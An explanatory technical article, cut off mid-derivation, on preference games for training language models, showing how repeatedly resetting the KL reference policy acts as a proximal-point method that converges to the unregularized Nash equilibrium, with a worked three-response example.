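# Resetting the reference policy as approximate proximal-point iteration in preference games

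## What is a preference game, and why does a fixed reference policy miss its equilibrium?

In a preference game, two players each choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. Each policy produces an action, and the player whose action a judge prefers wins. Researchers use these games to describe the training of language models on human preferences. Each policy is then a language model, its actions are responses to a prompt, and the judge is a person or another model that predicts what people prefer.

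Many of these training methods add a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty makes the game much easier to solve but changes its solution. One remedy is to solve the penalised game, make the solution the new reference policy, and solve again. This repeated resetting is a form of the proximal-point method, an optimisation algorithm from the 1970s.

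### Preferences that run in a circle

Write P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that the judge prefers response y to response y′. The usual way to train on such comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives every response a single score r(y), its reward, and assumes that

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which allows only transitive preferences. If most judges favour b over a and c over b, most must also favour c over a.

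A group of people can break that rule even when each person is consistent. Suppose a third of a population ranks a > c > b, another third ranks c > b > a, and the last third ranks b > a > c. Then two thirds prefer b to a, two thirds prefer c to b, and two thirds prefer a to c. No reward function fits these preferences, because it would need r(a) > r(c) > r(b) > r(a).

Language models that act as judges produce cycles too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences over long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Some of this is probably error. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more cycling with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge than with the stronger GPT-4-Turbo, and attributed the difference to biases that determine the choice when a judge cannot tell two answers apart. With GPT-4-Turbo, cycling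 generally increased as the compared models came closer in quality. That is a problem for training, where a model is often compared with near-copies of itself. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes an explanation other than error, which is that one model's choices mix several coherent orderings, much as a population's do.

How much the game formulation gains over a reward model depends on how many of these cycles are real preferences. If none are, the game formulation loses little in principle. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a reward function explains the preferences, the solution of the game is the policy that maximises that reward.

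### The game and its equilibrium

In the preference game, one player picks policy π₁, the other picks π₂, and the first player's payoff is P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − ½, where P(π₁ ≻ π₂) is the probability that π₁ is preferred to π₂. The second player receives the negative of this payoff, so the game is zero-sum. With a finite list of responses, the first player's payoff is π₁ᵀAπ₂, where the matrix A has entries P(row ≻ column) − ½.

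Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, constructed a game with three responses that will serve as the running example. In it b beats a with probability 0.9, c beats b with probability 0.9, and a beats c with probability 0.8. The payoff matrix is:

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| c | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

A single consistent ranking can satisfy at most two of "b over a", "c over b" and "a over c", so if everyone in a population has a consistent ranking, the three probabilities sum to at most 2. In this game they sum to 2.6. That makes it a harsh test case, which is useful for exposing how algorithms behave but provides little evidence of how often real preferences would cause the same trouble.

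No single response is safe to play, because each loses to one of the others more than half the time. Response c has the best average record against the other two (55%), and a method that scored responses one at a time might well choose it, but a beats c 80% of the time. A player can avoid this weakness by randomising. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. The theorem also gives the game a value v, the payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second player can prevent the first from exceeding. Swapping the players of a preference game turns v into −v and leaves the game unchanged, so v must be zero. An equilibrium policy therefore has a payoff of at least zero against every opponent, which means it wins at least half the time. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík,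 Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) named such a policy a von Neumann winner. Below, "unregularized equilibrium" means the same thing.

For the three-response game the equilibrium takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose the equilibrium policy π⋆ = (p_a, p_b, p_c) gives every response positive probability. No response can earn more than zero against π⋆, and π⋆ earns exactly zero against itself, so each of the three must earn exactly zero. That is the condition Aπ⋆ = 0:

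−0.4 p_b + 0.3 p_c = 0

0.4 p_a − 0.4 p_c = 0

−0.3 p_a + 0.4 p_b = 0

The second line gives p_a = p_c and the first gives p_b = ¾ p_c. Since the probabilities sum to one, π⋆ = (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), or roughly (0.364, 0.273, 0.364). Liu and colleagues start every algorithm from the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which plays b too often. An opponent who always answers c beats it 64% of the time. The excess over one half, 0.14, is the policy's exploitability, the most any opponent can gain against it. Exploitability is zero only at an unregularized equilibrium.

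### Why self-play circles outwards

An obvious way to look for π⋆ is to let a policy play against itself and shift probability towards whatever wins. One learner is enough, because Swamy and colleagues proved that two identical learners in a symmetric game would make identical updates.

Mirror descent makes this precise. At each step it maximises the payoff against the current policy π_t, minus 1/η times a measure of distance from π_t, where η is the step size. The distance is a Bregman divergence: pick a convex function φ and set D(p‖q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − ⟨∇φ(q), p − q⟩. Half the squared length of a vector, as φ, yields half the squared Euclidean distance. Negative entropy yields the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

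KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

which is zero only when p = q and which is not symmetric in its two arguments. With KL divergence, mirror descent becomes the multiplicative weights update:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η (Aπ_t)_y).

Here (Aπ_t)_y is the payoff of response y against the current policy. From (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with η = 0.3, one update gives about (0.193, 0.494, 0.313). The update correctly moves probability towards c, but it also slightly increases the KL divergence from the equilibrium, KL(π⋆‖π), from 0.1220 to 0.1224.

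It goes up at every step. Substituting the update into the definition of KL divergence, and using the fact that every policy has payoff zero against π⋆, leaves

KL(π⋆‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π⋆‖π_t) = log Σ π_t(y) exp(η (Aπ_t)_y).

The average payoff of π_t against itself is zero and the exponential function is convex, so the sum is at least 1 and its logarithm is at least 0. The increase is zero only at the equilibrium. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) uses essentially this argument for games with an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. It proves that play with any small constant step moves towards the boundary, where some responses have almost no probability. If that equilibrium is unique and the step is small enough, at least two of the probabilities fall towards zero and recover infinitely often.

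A smaller step size slows the outward drift but doesn't stop it. In continuous time the drift disappears, but the circling remains. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) showed that almost every continuous-time trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, whichever regulariser the players use. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) found that the outward drift occurs in discrete time even with some decreasing step sizes.

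### What averaging can and cannot do

The average of the policies from all rounds is much less exploitable. Regret is the amount by which the best fixed response in hindsight would have outscored the learner. In self-play the learner's own payoff is always zero, so after T rounds no response y has a total payoff Σ(Aπ_t)_y above the regret. Dividing by T shows that no response has a payoff above regret/T against the average policy. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average policy's exploitability shrinks to zero.

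That is average-iterate convergence, and it depends on the choice of step size, a condition that summaries often omit. As Cheung notes, Freund and Schapire tune the step size to the number of rounds T in their classical result, which gives an error of order 1/√T. With a constant step size, the same analysis only bounds the error by a multiple of the step size.

For language models, the larger problem is that the average policy is impractical to deploy. It is a mixture of the models' output probabilities, so using it means keeping every past model available. Liu and colleagues knew of no one who had done this, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) also cites the memory it would require. Averaging the parameters into one model takes less memory but only approximates the mixture. Practitioners therefore want last-iterate convergence, in which the current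 policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

### Adding a penalty

A penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy π_ref provides last-iterate convergence. The payoff becomes

π₁ᵀAπ₂ − τ KL(π₁‖π_ref) + τ KL(π₂‖π_ref),

where τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Each player now pays for its own distance from the reference. Against an opponent who plays π, the best reply is proportional to π_ref · exp(Aπ/τ), and at a symmetric equilibrium the best reply to π is π. So the equilibrium of the penalised game, the regularized equilibrium, solves the fixed-point equation

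π ∝ π_ref · exp(Aπ/τ).

The equation has only one solution. If π and π′ both solve it, taking logarithms and subtracting gives log π − log π′ = A(π − π′)/τ plus a constant. Multiplying both sides by π − π′ and summing over responses turns the left side into KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π). The right side is zero because in a symmetric zero-sum game any vector's payoff against itself is zero. Both divergences must therefore be zero, so π = π′.

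The penalty also stops the outward spiral. Mirror descent on the penalised game has the update

π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^(1−ητ) · π_ref^(ητ) · exp(η Aπ_k),

so every step pulls the policy part of the way back to π_ref. Liu and colleagues prove that for η ≤ τ/(τ² + ½) the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ητ/2 per step. With τ = 0.1 and the largest step that the theorem covers, that is about 1% per step, or a halving in about 70 steps. The condition is sufficient and not necessary: their own experiment used τ = 0.1 with η = 0.3, beyond the theorem's range, and still converged.

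### Nash-MD and the penalised target

Munos and colleagues made this regularized equilibrium the target for language models, with an algorithm called Nash-MD. It differs from the update above only in that the policy competes against the geometric mixture π_k^(1−ητ) · π_ref^(ητ), normalised to sum to one, rather than against π_k, as in ordinary mirror descent. With a decreasing step size, the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the current policy, without averaging.

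They tried a neural-network version on text summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The version that mixed in the reference with weight 0.125 won 59% of comparisons against plain self-play and 84% against a policy trained only to beat the reference. But they had not tuned each method individually, and they presented the experiment as a demonstration that the approach can work in practice. They did not claim that one method was superior.

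### The size of the bias

The regularized equilibrium generally differs from π⋆. In the three-response game Aπ⋆ = 0, so putting π⋆ into the fixed-point equation reduces it to π⋆ = π_ref, which means that π⋆ is the regularized equilibrium only if it was already the reference. With (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) as the reference and τ = 0.1, the solution is about (0.275, 0.280, 0.445), and c beats that policy 52.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues saw Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) designed for the penalised game in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, settle on a policy other than π⋆.

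What survives of the 50% guarantee follows from the penalised payoff. The regularized equilibrium π_τ wins against an opponent π with probability at least

½ − τ [KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_τ‖π_ref)].

The equilibrium policy of the KL-regularized game wins at least 50% of the time against opponents that stay as close to the reference as it does, but it may lose to those further away. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this by claiming the 50% win rate only where the KL terms are negligible.

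Whether this bias is a defect depends on why the penalty was added. Munos and colleagues wanted it partly to keep the policy close to the reference, because a learned preference model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, and because the reference may be a policy already known to be safe. Someone with those concerns may prefer the regularized equilibrium to π⋆, but the bias is only a drawback for someone who added the penalty just to make training converge.

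Lowering the penalty strength τ reduces the bias but also slows the guaranteed convergence. When τ is very large, the exponent Aπ/τ is close to zero and the solution stays close to π_ref. When τ is very small, even slight differences in payoff produce enormous exponents, so the responses the solution uses must be almost equally good, which brings it close to an unregularized equilibrium. More exactly, no response y can gain more than τ log(1/π_ref(y)) against the solution. For small τ, the proven shrinkage per step is roughly τ², so a penalty ten times weaker can need about a hundred times as many steps.

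One way to remove the bias is to keep the reference fixed and shrink τ towards zero during training, though the games become harder to solve as τ shrinks. The other is to keep τ fixed and move the reference, since a game penalised towards π⋆ has π⋆ as its solution for any τ. Because π⋆ isn't known beforehand, the new reference has to come from solving the penalised game.

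## Why does each reset solve a proximal subproblem?

Each outer step solves the game penalised towards the current reference policy, π_t, and makes the solution, π_{t+1}, the new reference. This is exactly a proximal step with step size 1/τ, because the equation that defines the regularized equilibrium also defines a proximal step. The equivalence holds only for the exact solution. An algorithm that resets after a single update is doing ordinary mirror descent, which spirals away from the equilibrium.

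### The proximal-point method

To minimise a convex function f, gradient descent moves from z_t against the gradient measured at z_t. The proximal-point method solves a small minimisation problem at every step instead:

z_{t+1} = argmin_z f(z) + (1/(2c)) ‖z − z_t‖²

Here c > 0 is the step size. Setting the derivative to zero gives z_{t+1} = z_t − c∇f(z_{t+1}), which is a gradient step with the gradient evaluated at the new point, z_{t+1}.

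Martinet (1970), in *Brève communication. Régularisation d'inéquations variationnelles par approximations successives*, introduced the method for variational inequalities, a class of problems that covers both minimisation and the search for equilibria. Rockafellar (1976), in *Monotone Operators and the Proximal Point Algorithm*, extended it to monotone operators in general. An operator T attaches one or more vectors to each point z. It is monotone if

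⟨z − z′, w − w′⟩ ≥ 0

whenever w belongs to T(z) and w′ to T(z′). The gradient of a convex function is the standard example. Solving the problem means finding a point z with 0 ∈ T(z), which for a gradient is a minimum. The proximal step from z_t is the point z_{t+1} that satisfies

z_t ∈ z_{t+1} + cT(z_{t+1}).

If T is maximal, meaning that adding any more vectors to it would break monotonicity, exactly one point satisfies this condition. That point equals z_t only if z_t is already a solution.

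Rockafellar also wrote out the case of two opposed players, where one chooses x to minimise L(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximise it. The proximal step then finds the equilibrium of

L(x, y) + (1/(2c)) ‖x − x_t‖² − (1/(2c)) ‖y − y_t‖².

Each player's objective penalises moving away from its own previous position. This is the penalised preference game with squared distance in place of KL divergence.

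### The preference game as a monotone operator

Because the preference game is symmetric, one policy is enough to describe it. Its operator is

T(π) = −Aπ + N(π),

where N(π) accounts for the constraint that probabilities are non-negative and sum to one. When every response has positive probability, N(π) contains only constant vectors, which have the same entry for every response. So 0 ∈ T(π) means that all responses have the same payoff against π, which is the condition that gave the equilibrium of the three-response game.

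The payoff part of the operator is monotone but not strongly monotone. Because A is antisymmetric, (π − π′)ᵀ(−A)(π − π′) is zero for any two policies, so the payoff part doesn't pull different policies together. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025), which studies games with hidden information such as poker, identifies this lack of strong monotonicity as the reason equilibria are hard to compute directly. Adding the gradient of τ KL(π‖π_ref) changes this product from zero to τ[KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π)], which is positive whenever the policies differ. This is the same sum of divergences that made the regularized equilibrium unique.

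### Measuring distance with a Bregman divergence

Squared distance is an awkward measure for probabilities, partly because a Euclidean step can set some of them to zero. The proximal-point method also works with other Bregman divergences. Nemirovski, in *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities*, published in 2004, described this version as already well studied. For an operator that consists of a single-valued part F and the constraint vectors N, the step is

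∇φ(z_t) ∈ ∇φ(z_{t+1}) + cF(z_{t+1}) + N(z_{t+1}).

If φ is half the squared length, then ∇φ(z) = z and the step is Rockafellar's. If φ is negative entropy, then ∇φ(π) = log π + 1, and the step adds and subtracts log-probabilities. In that case, a response with positive probability under π_t keeps positive probability under π_{t+1}.

Nemirovski called the method "conceptual" because each step requires solving another variational inequality, which is a substantial problem in itself. His paper is mainly about how to avoid solving it exactly.

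### From regularized equilibrium to proximal step

The equivalence now takes four steps, which follow a lemma that Liu and colleagues proved for COMAL.

First, by definition, each player's equilibrium policy is a best reply to the other's, and both players use π_{t+1}. The opponent's penalty does not depend on the player's own choice, so it drops out:

π_{t+1} = argmax_π πᵀAπ_{t+1} − τ KL(π‖π_t).

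Second, dividing by τ does not change the maximiser:

π_{t+1} = argmax_π ⟨Aπ_{t+1}/τ, π⟩ − KL(π‖π_t).

Third, at the maximum no shift of probability between two responses can help, so the derivative must be the same for every response:

Aπ_{t+1}/τ − log π_{t+1} + log π_t = constant.

Fourth, log π_{t+1} − log π_t equals ∇φ(π_{t+1}) − ∇φ(π_t) when φ is negative entropy. Writing F(π) = −Aπ and rearranging gives

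∇φ(π_t) = ∇φ(π_{t+1}) + (1/τ)F(π_{t+1}) + constant.

This is the Bregman proximal step with c = 1/τ, and the constant comes from N. Every line of the derivation is reversible, so the proximal step from π_t is also the regularized equilibrium with reference π_t. A stronger penalty gives a shorter proximal step. With several prompts, the derivation applies to each one separately.

The derivation depends on the direction of the KL divergence. With the penalty KL(π_t‖π), the third line would contain the ratio π_t/π_{t+1} instead of a difference of logarithms, so the fourth line would not follow.

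Yu and colleagues treat the outer step as an operator that maps a reference policy to the regularized equilibrium. They prove, for general Bregman divergences, that an interior policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when this operator leaves it unchanged. In the preference game, if π_{t+1} = π_t, the logarithms in the third line cancel, so all payoffs must be equal. Resets therefore stop changing the policy only at an unregularized equilibrium, whatever the value of τ. Showing that they converge to one requires a separate proof.

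### Old opponent or new opponent

Taking exponentials of the third line gives the update that an exact outer step performs, which resembles a mirror descent step of size 1/τ:

| | update from π_t |
|---|---|
| explicit step (mirror descent) | π_{t+1} ∝ π_t · exp(Aπ_t/τ) |
| implicit step (proximal) | π_{t+1} ∝ π_t · exp(Aπ_{t+1}/τ) |

The explicit step computes the new policy directly from payoffs against the known old policy π_t. The implicit step uses payoffs against the new policy π_{t+1} itself, so π_{t+1} appears on both sides of the equation. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the new policy as a fixed point of the best-response operator.

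Liu and colleagues point out that standard RLHF has the form of a single such maximisation, where the objective is expected reward minus a KL penalty. An explicit step is then a round of RLHF in which a response's reward is its win rate against the current model. In an implicit step, the reward is the response's win rate against the model that the round will produce.

The difference decides whether the policy spirals out or in. The simplest case is a game on the plane in which one player picks a number x to minimise xy and the other picks y to maximise it. The equilibrium is (0, 0). An explicit step of size c with Euclidean distance is

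x′ = x − cy, y′ = y + cx,

and squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = (1 + c²)(x² + y²), so the players move away from the equilibrium. The implicit step is

x′ = x − cy′, y′ = y + cx′.

Moving the new values to the left, squaring both equations and adding them gives (1 + c²)(x′² + y′²) = x² + y². Each implicit step shrinks the distance by the same factor that an explicit step increases it by.

### Why one inner step is not enough

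In practice an algorithm approximates π_{t+1} with K inner steps, the updates it makes between two resets. Call the policies along the way μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, starting from μ₀ = π_t. In this notation, the mirror descent update for the penalised game is

μ_{k+1} ∝ μ_k^(1−ητ) · π_t^(ητ) · exp(ηAμ_k).

In the first inner step μ₀ and π_t are the same policy, so the two powers combine into π_t and leave

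μ₁ ∝ π_t · exp(ηAπ_t).

The penalty strength τ no longer appears because the KL penalty does not push the policy in any direction at π = π_t. The gradient of KL(π‖π_t) with respect to the probability of a response y is log(π(y)/π_t(y)) + 1, which equals 1 for every response when π = π_t. Adding the same constant to every entry of a gradient has no effect once the probabilities are normalised.

The KL penalty therefore has no effect in a method that resets after every inner step. Each gradient is computed at the new reference policy, where the penalty's gradient is zero, so the iterates are those of plain mirror descent with step size η. In the three-response game, they spiral outwards for every value of τ. An implementation can include a reference policy, a KL penalty and regular resets and still diverge.

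### Two inner steps and mirror-prox

Taking logarithms of the inner update twice, and leaving out the normalising constants, gives

log μ₂ = log π_t + η(1 − ητ)Aπ_t + ηAμ₁.

If ητ = 1, the payoff against the old policy drops out, and two inner steps amount to

μ₁ ∝ π_t · exp(ηAπ_t),

μ₂ ∝ π_t · exp(ηAμ₁).

This is mirror-prox, which Nemirovski derived from the conceptual method. The first line is a trial step to guess where the opponent will be. The second is the real step, taken from π_t against that guess. Nemirovski notes that with squared Euclidean distance, mirror-prox becomes the extragradient method that Korpelevich proposed in 1976.

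In the INPO loss, as Liu and colleagues write it, the language model learns to match a target for the log-probability ratio of a preferred and a rejected response. The target mixes the reference policy, with weight ητ, and the current policy, with weight 1 − ητ, and adds a constant. At ητ = 1, the current policy leaves the target and affects training only by generating the responses that the judge compares. The second inner step thus trains towards a target built on the same reference as the first, using fresh responses from μ₁. One mirror-prox iteration needs two rounds of sampling and two of optimisation.

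With more inner steps, the general pattern is

log μ_K = log π_t + η [Aμ_{K−1} + (1 − ητ)Aμ_{K−2} + … + (1 − ητ)^(K−1) Aπ_t].

The most recent opponent has the largest weight, and the weight is multiplied by 1 − ητ for each step back. The weights, including the η in front, add up to (1 − (1 − ητ)^K)/τ, which approaches 1/τ as K grows. If the inner policies converge, the sum approaches Aπ_{t+1}/τ and the result is the exact proximal step.

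The size of ητ determines how soon that happens. Liu and colleagues set η = 0.3 and τ = 0.1 for the three-response game, so ητ = 0.03. Two inner steps then put weights of 0.291 and 0.3 on the two payoffs, so they differ little from two ordinary mirror descent steps. Two inner steps are mirror-prox only at ητ = 1. With these settings, the total weight takes 23 inner steps to reach half of 1/τ.

When ητ = 1, every inner step applies the same map, μ_{k+1} ∝ π_t · exp(Aμ_k/τ). Nemirovski proved that a map of this kind is a contraction if the step size is small enough. Each application then shrinks the distance between any two points by a factor of at least √2, so the iterates converge to the map's unique fixed point, which is the exact proximal step.

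He then proved that two applications are enough for his convergence bound, which states that the error after N outer steps is at most a constant divided by N. μ₂ satisfies the inequality on which the proof depends, but it need not equal the exact solution. The bound applies only to the average of the trial policies, not to the last one.

Nemirovski's condition requires a strong penalty in preference games. The entries of A are at most ½ in absolute value, so the map multiplies distances by at most 1/(2τ), where distance is the sum of absolute differences in probability. The map is therefore a contraction when τ is above 0.5, and it meets his condition when τ is at least 0.71. At τ = 0.71, one outer step can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of about 4, because their payoffs differ by at most 1. That is a modest change for a language model, whose responses can differ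 in probability by many orders of magnitude.

### One outer step in the three-response game

In the three-response game, let τ = 0.5 and η = 2, so ητ = 1, and let the reference be the usual starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The payoffs against the reference are −0.11 for a, −0.04 for b and 0.14 for c. The first inner step multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(−0.22), exp(−0.08) and exp(0.28) and normalises them. The second starts again from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) but uses the payoffs against the policy produced by the first step, which are about −0.064, −0.093 and 0.134.

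| inner steps | policy (a, b, c) | KL divergence from π⋆ | probability out of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.200, 0.500, 0.300) | 0.1220 | 0.087 |
| 1 | (0.158, 0.453, 0.390) | 0.1409 | 0.024 |
| 2 | (0.179, 0.422, 0.399) | 0.1052 | 0.012 |
| 3 | (0.185, 0.429, 0.386) | 0.1001 | 0.004 |
| 4 | (0.182, 0.433, 0.385) | 0.1048 | 0.002 |
| exact | (0.182, 0.432, 0.387) | 0.1048 | 0 |

The last column is the amount of probability that would have to move between responses to turn the policy into the exact proximal step.

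The single explicit step raises the divergence by 15%. The second inner step brings it below its starting value and within 0.0004 of the exact proximal step's divergence. The third step's divergence is lower than the exact step's, but only by coincidence. The inner steps converge to the proximal step, not to π⋆, and can pass through policies nearer to π⋆ on the way. The last column, which measures progress towards the proximal step, falls at every step.

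After a single step, exploitability distinguishes the explicit step from the exact proximal step less clearly. It falls from 0.140 to 0.134 with the explicit step or 0.118 with the proximal step, so even the explicit step looks like an improvement. Three more explicit steps, with a reset after each, bring exploitability to 0.106, 0.073 and then 0.129 as the policy circles past the equilibrium, while the KL divergence climbs steadily to 0.214. A few rounds of falling exploitability are therefore weak evidence that a method is taking proximal steps.

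Nemirovski's two-step theorem requires τ to be at least about 0.57 in this game, so τ = 0.5 is slightly too small. The map is still a contraction at τ = 0.5, because the largest entry of A is 0.4 and 0.4/0.5 is less than one. Full-length inner steps fail when τ is much smaller. For references near π⋆, linearising the map shows that each application multiplies a small error by about 0.21/τ. At τ = 0.1 the error roughly doubles with each application, so more inner steps move the policy further from the proximal step.

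Shorter inner steps solve this problem. Liu and colleagues proved that, for any τ, the inner steps in the penalised game converge to the exact proximal step if the step size η stays within a limit. That limit always keeps ητ below one, so it excludes the mirror-prox setting. At τ = 0.1, the longest inner step allowed is about 0.196, or about a fiftieth of the full length 1/τ.

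## Why do repeated resets reach the unregularized equilibrium?

Every exact outer step moves the policy closer to every unregularized equilibrium by at least the length of the step. The policy therefore converges to an equilibrium for any fixed penalty strength τ. With KL divergence, however, most of the theory gives no bound on how many outer steps the current policy needs to get close to one.

### Each outer step moves closer to every equilibrium

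Let π_t be the reference policy, π_{t+1} the exact solution of the game penalised towards it, and π⋆ any unregularized equilibrium. The key inequality holds for any Bregman divergence D:

D(π⋆‖π_t) ≥ D(π⋆‖π_{t+1}) + D(π_{t+1}‖π_t).

The proof starts from the fact that π_{t+1} is a best reply to itself in the penalised game. Shifting it slightly towards another policy π cannot raise its penalised payoff, so

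⟨Aπ_{t+1}, π − π_{t+1}⟩ ≤ τ⟨∇φ(π_{t+1}) − ∇φ(π_t), π − π_{t+1}⟩.

Because A is antisymmetric, π_{t+1} has payoff zero against itself, and the left side is simply πᵀAπ_{t+1}. For the right side, writing out the definition of D gives the three-point identity:

D(π‖π_t) = D(π‖π_{t+1}) + D(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + ⟨∇φ(π_{t+1}) − ∇φ(π_t), π − π_{t+1}⟩.

With squared Euclidean distance, this is the law of cosines. Substituting it into the first condition gives, for every policy π,

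πᵀAπ_{t+1} ≤ τ[D(π‖π_t) − D(π‖π_{t+1}) − D(π_{t+1}‖π_t)].

When π is π⋆, the left side is at least zero, because an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. This gives the key inequality, that the bracket is also at least zero.

Liu and colleagues prove the inequality this way for KL divergence. Yu and colleagues use monotonicity instead of antisymmetry, which extends the proof to other Bregman divergences and to games with hidden information.

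With KL divergence the optimality condition is an equation, so the progress made by an outer step has an exact formula:

KL(π⋆‖π_t) − KL(π⋆‖π_{t+1}) = KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + π⋆ᵀAπ_{t+1}/τ.

The first term on the right is the length of the step, and the second measures by how much π⋆ beats the new policy. If π⋆ has full support, meaning that it gives every response positive probability, every response ties against it, so the second term is zero and the key inequality becomes an equality. In the three-response game with τ = 0.5, the first outer step has length 0.0172, which equals the drop in divergence from 0.1220 to 0.1048.

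An explicit step does the reverse: when π⋆ has full support, it raises the divergence by exactly KL(π_t‖π_{t+1}).

### From a falling divergence to convergence

A divergence that keeps falling could still level off above zero. We need two more facts about the outer step to rule this out. The first, already established, is that the step leaves a policy with full support unchanged if and only if that policy is an equilibrium.

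The second fact is that the outer step is continuous, so similar references lead to similar solutions. Suppose the references ρ and ρ′ lead to the solutions π and π′. The subtraction that proved the regularized equilibrium unique also works with two different references, and it leaves

KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π) = ⟨log ρ − log ρ′, π − π′⟩.

By Pinsker's inequality, the left side is at least the square of the sum of absolute differences between π and π′. That sum is therefore no larger than the largest change in any response's log-probability between the two references. If no log-probability changes by more than 0.01, the solution's probabilities change by at most 0.01 in total. Yu and colleagues prove the general result for strongly convex φ.

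Convergence now follows when π⋆ has full support:

1. Adding up the key inequality over all outer steps shows that the step lengths D(π_{t+1}‖π_t) sum to at most D(π⋆‖π_1), where π_1 is the starting policy. The lengths must therefore shrink to zero.
2. KL(π⋆‖π_t) never exceeds its starting value, but it would go to infinity if the probability of a response used by π⋆ went to zero. All probabilities therefore stay above some positive floor, and a subsequence of the policies converges to a full-support policy π_∞.
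3. By continuity, an outer step from π_∞ has length zero, so π_∞ is an equilibrium.
4. The key inequality therefore applies to π_∞ too. The divergence from π_∞ never rises, and it goes to zero along the subsequence, so it goes to zero along the whole sequence.

### What the published theorems assume

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, 2020) proved an early version of this result for monotone games with hidden information, a class that includes two-player zero-sum games. Their theorem requires every equilibrium to be interior, meaning it gives every action positive probability. They conjectured that the result also holds without this condition.

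Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes that at least one equilibrium has the same support as the starting model and that each penalised game is solved exactly. For any τ > 0, the KL divergence from that equilibrium then never rises, and the policies converge to an equilibrium.

Yu and colleagues prove convergence for iterative magnetic mirror descent, which runs mirror descent on the penalised game until it converges and then resets the reference. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with hidden information and any strongly convex φ. It assumes some equilibrium lies in the interior of φ's domain and every solution stays there. Under these assumptions, the divergence from that equilibrium strictly decreases until the policy is an equilibrium.

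How restrictive this assumption is depends on φ. Negative entropy is defined only for non-negative numbers, so an equilibrium that gives some response zero probability lies on the edge of its domain. Half the squared length is defined everywhere, so with squared Euclidean distance the assumption excludes no equilibrium.

The broadest result is Theorem 5.8 of *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2024), which covers monotone games with any number of players and any penalty that is a Bregman divergence of a strongly convex function. If each solve is exact, the reference policies converge to an equilibrium. The theorem places no condition on the equilibrium's support, but with KL divergence the starting policy needs full support. For example, a policy that always gives response a in the three-response game never changes under KL outer steps, although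 b beats a 90% of the time.

Another theorem by Abe and colleagues covers penalties outside the Bregman family, including KL divergence with its arguments reversed. Updates with that penalty are not proximal-point steps, but solving each regularized game exactly and then resetting the reference policy still converges to the set of equilibria from any starting policy with full support.

### Why τ can stay fixed

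After each reset, the penalty pulls the next policy towards the latest one. This pull weakens as the outer steps get shorter, even though τ stays the same.

The proof works for every positive τ, and Liu and colleagues note that τ may also change between outer steps without having to decrease. What τ does change is the number of outer steps. Near the equilibrium of the three-response game, linearising the outer step shows that each one divides the KL divergence by about 1 + 0.0436/τ²:

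| τ | share of the divergence left after one outer step | outer steps for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 29 |
| 1 | 96% | 108 |
| 2 | 99% | 425 |

When τ is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the number of outer steps. The policy moves only half as far in each step, and for short steps KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. When τ is small, a single outer step removes most of the divergence. At τ = 0.1, the first step from the usual starting policy lowers it from 0.1220 to about 0.021. The table counts only outer steps, though, and a smaller τ makes each penalised game harder to solve.

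Keeping τ fixed also avoids a practical difficulty with shrinking the penalty towards zero. Yu and colleagues tried this in Kuhn poker, a three-card game small enough for them to compute exploitability exactly. They estimated gradients from sampled play and lowered the penalty strength linearly from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001. In every setting, exploitability fell at first and then rose as the penalty weakened, even when they also shrank the step size. They acknowledge that careful tuning might help.

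Perolat and colleagues had more success with a decaying penalty in Leduc poker, a slightly larger game. They got their best result by lowering the penalty strength from 1 to 0.05, but they warn that training might diverge at low strengths. Neither experiment rules out a decaying penalty, but both suggest that very small values are risky when gradients are noisy.

### How many outer steps are enough?

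The general inequality holds for every comparison policy π, not only for equilibria, and this gives a bound on exploitability. Adding it up over T exact outer steps cancels all the intermediate divergences:

Σ πᵀAπ_{t+1} ≤ τ[KL(π‖π_1) − KL(π‖π_{T+1})] ≤ τ KL(π‖π_1).

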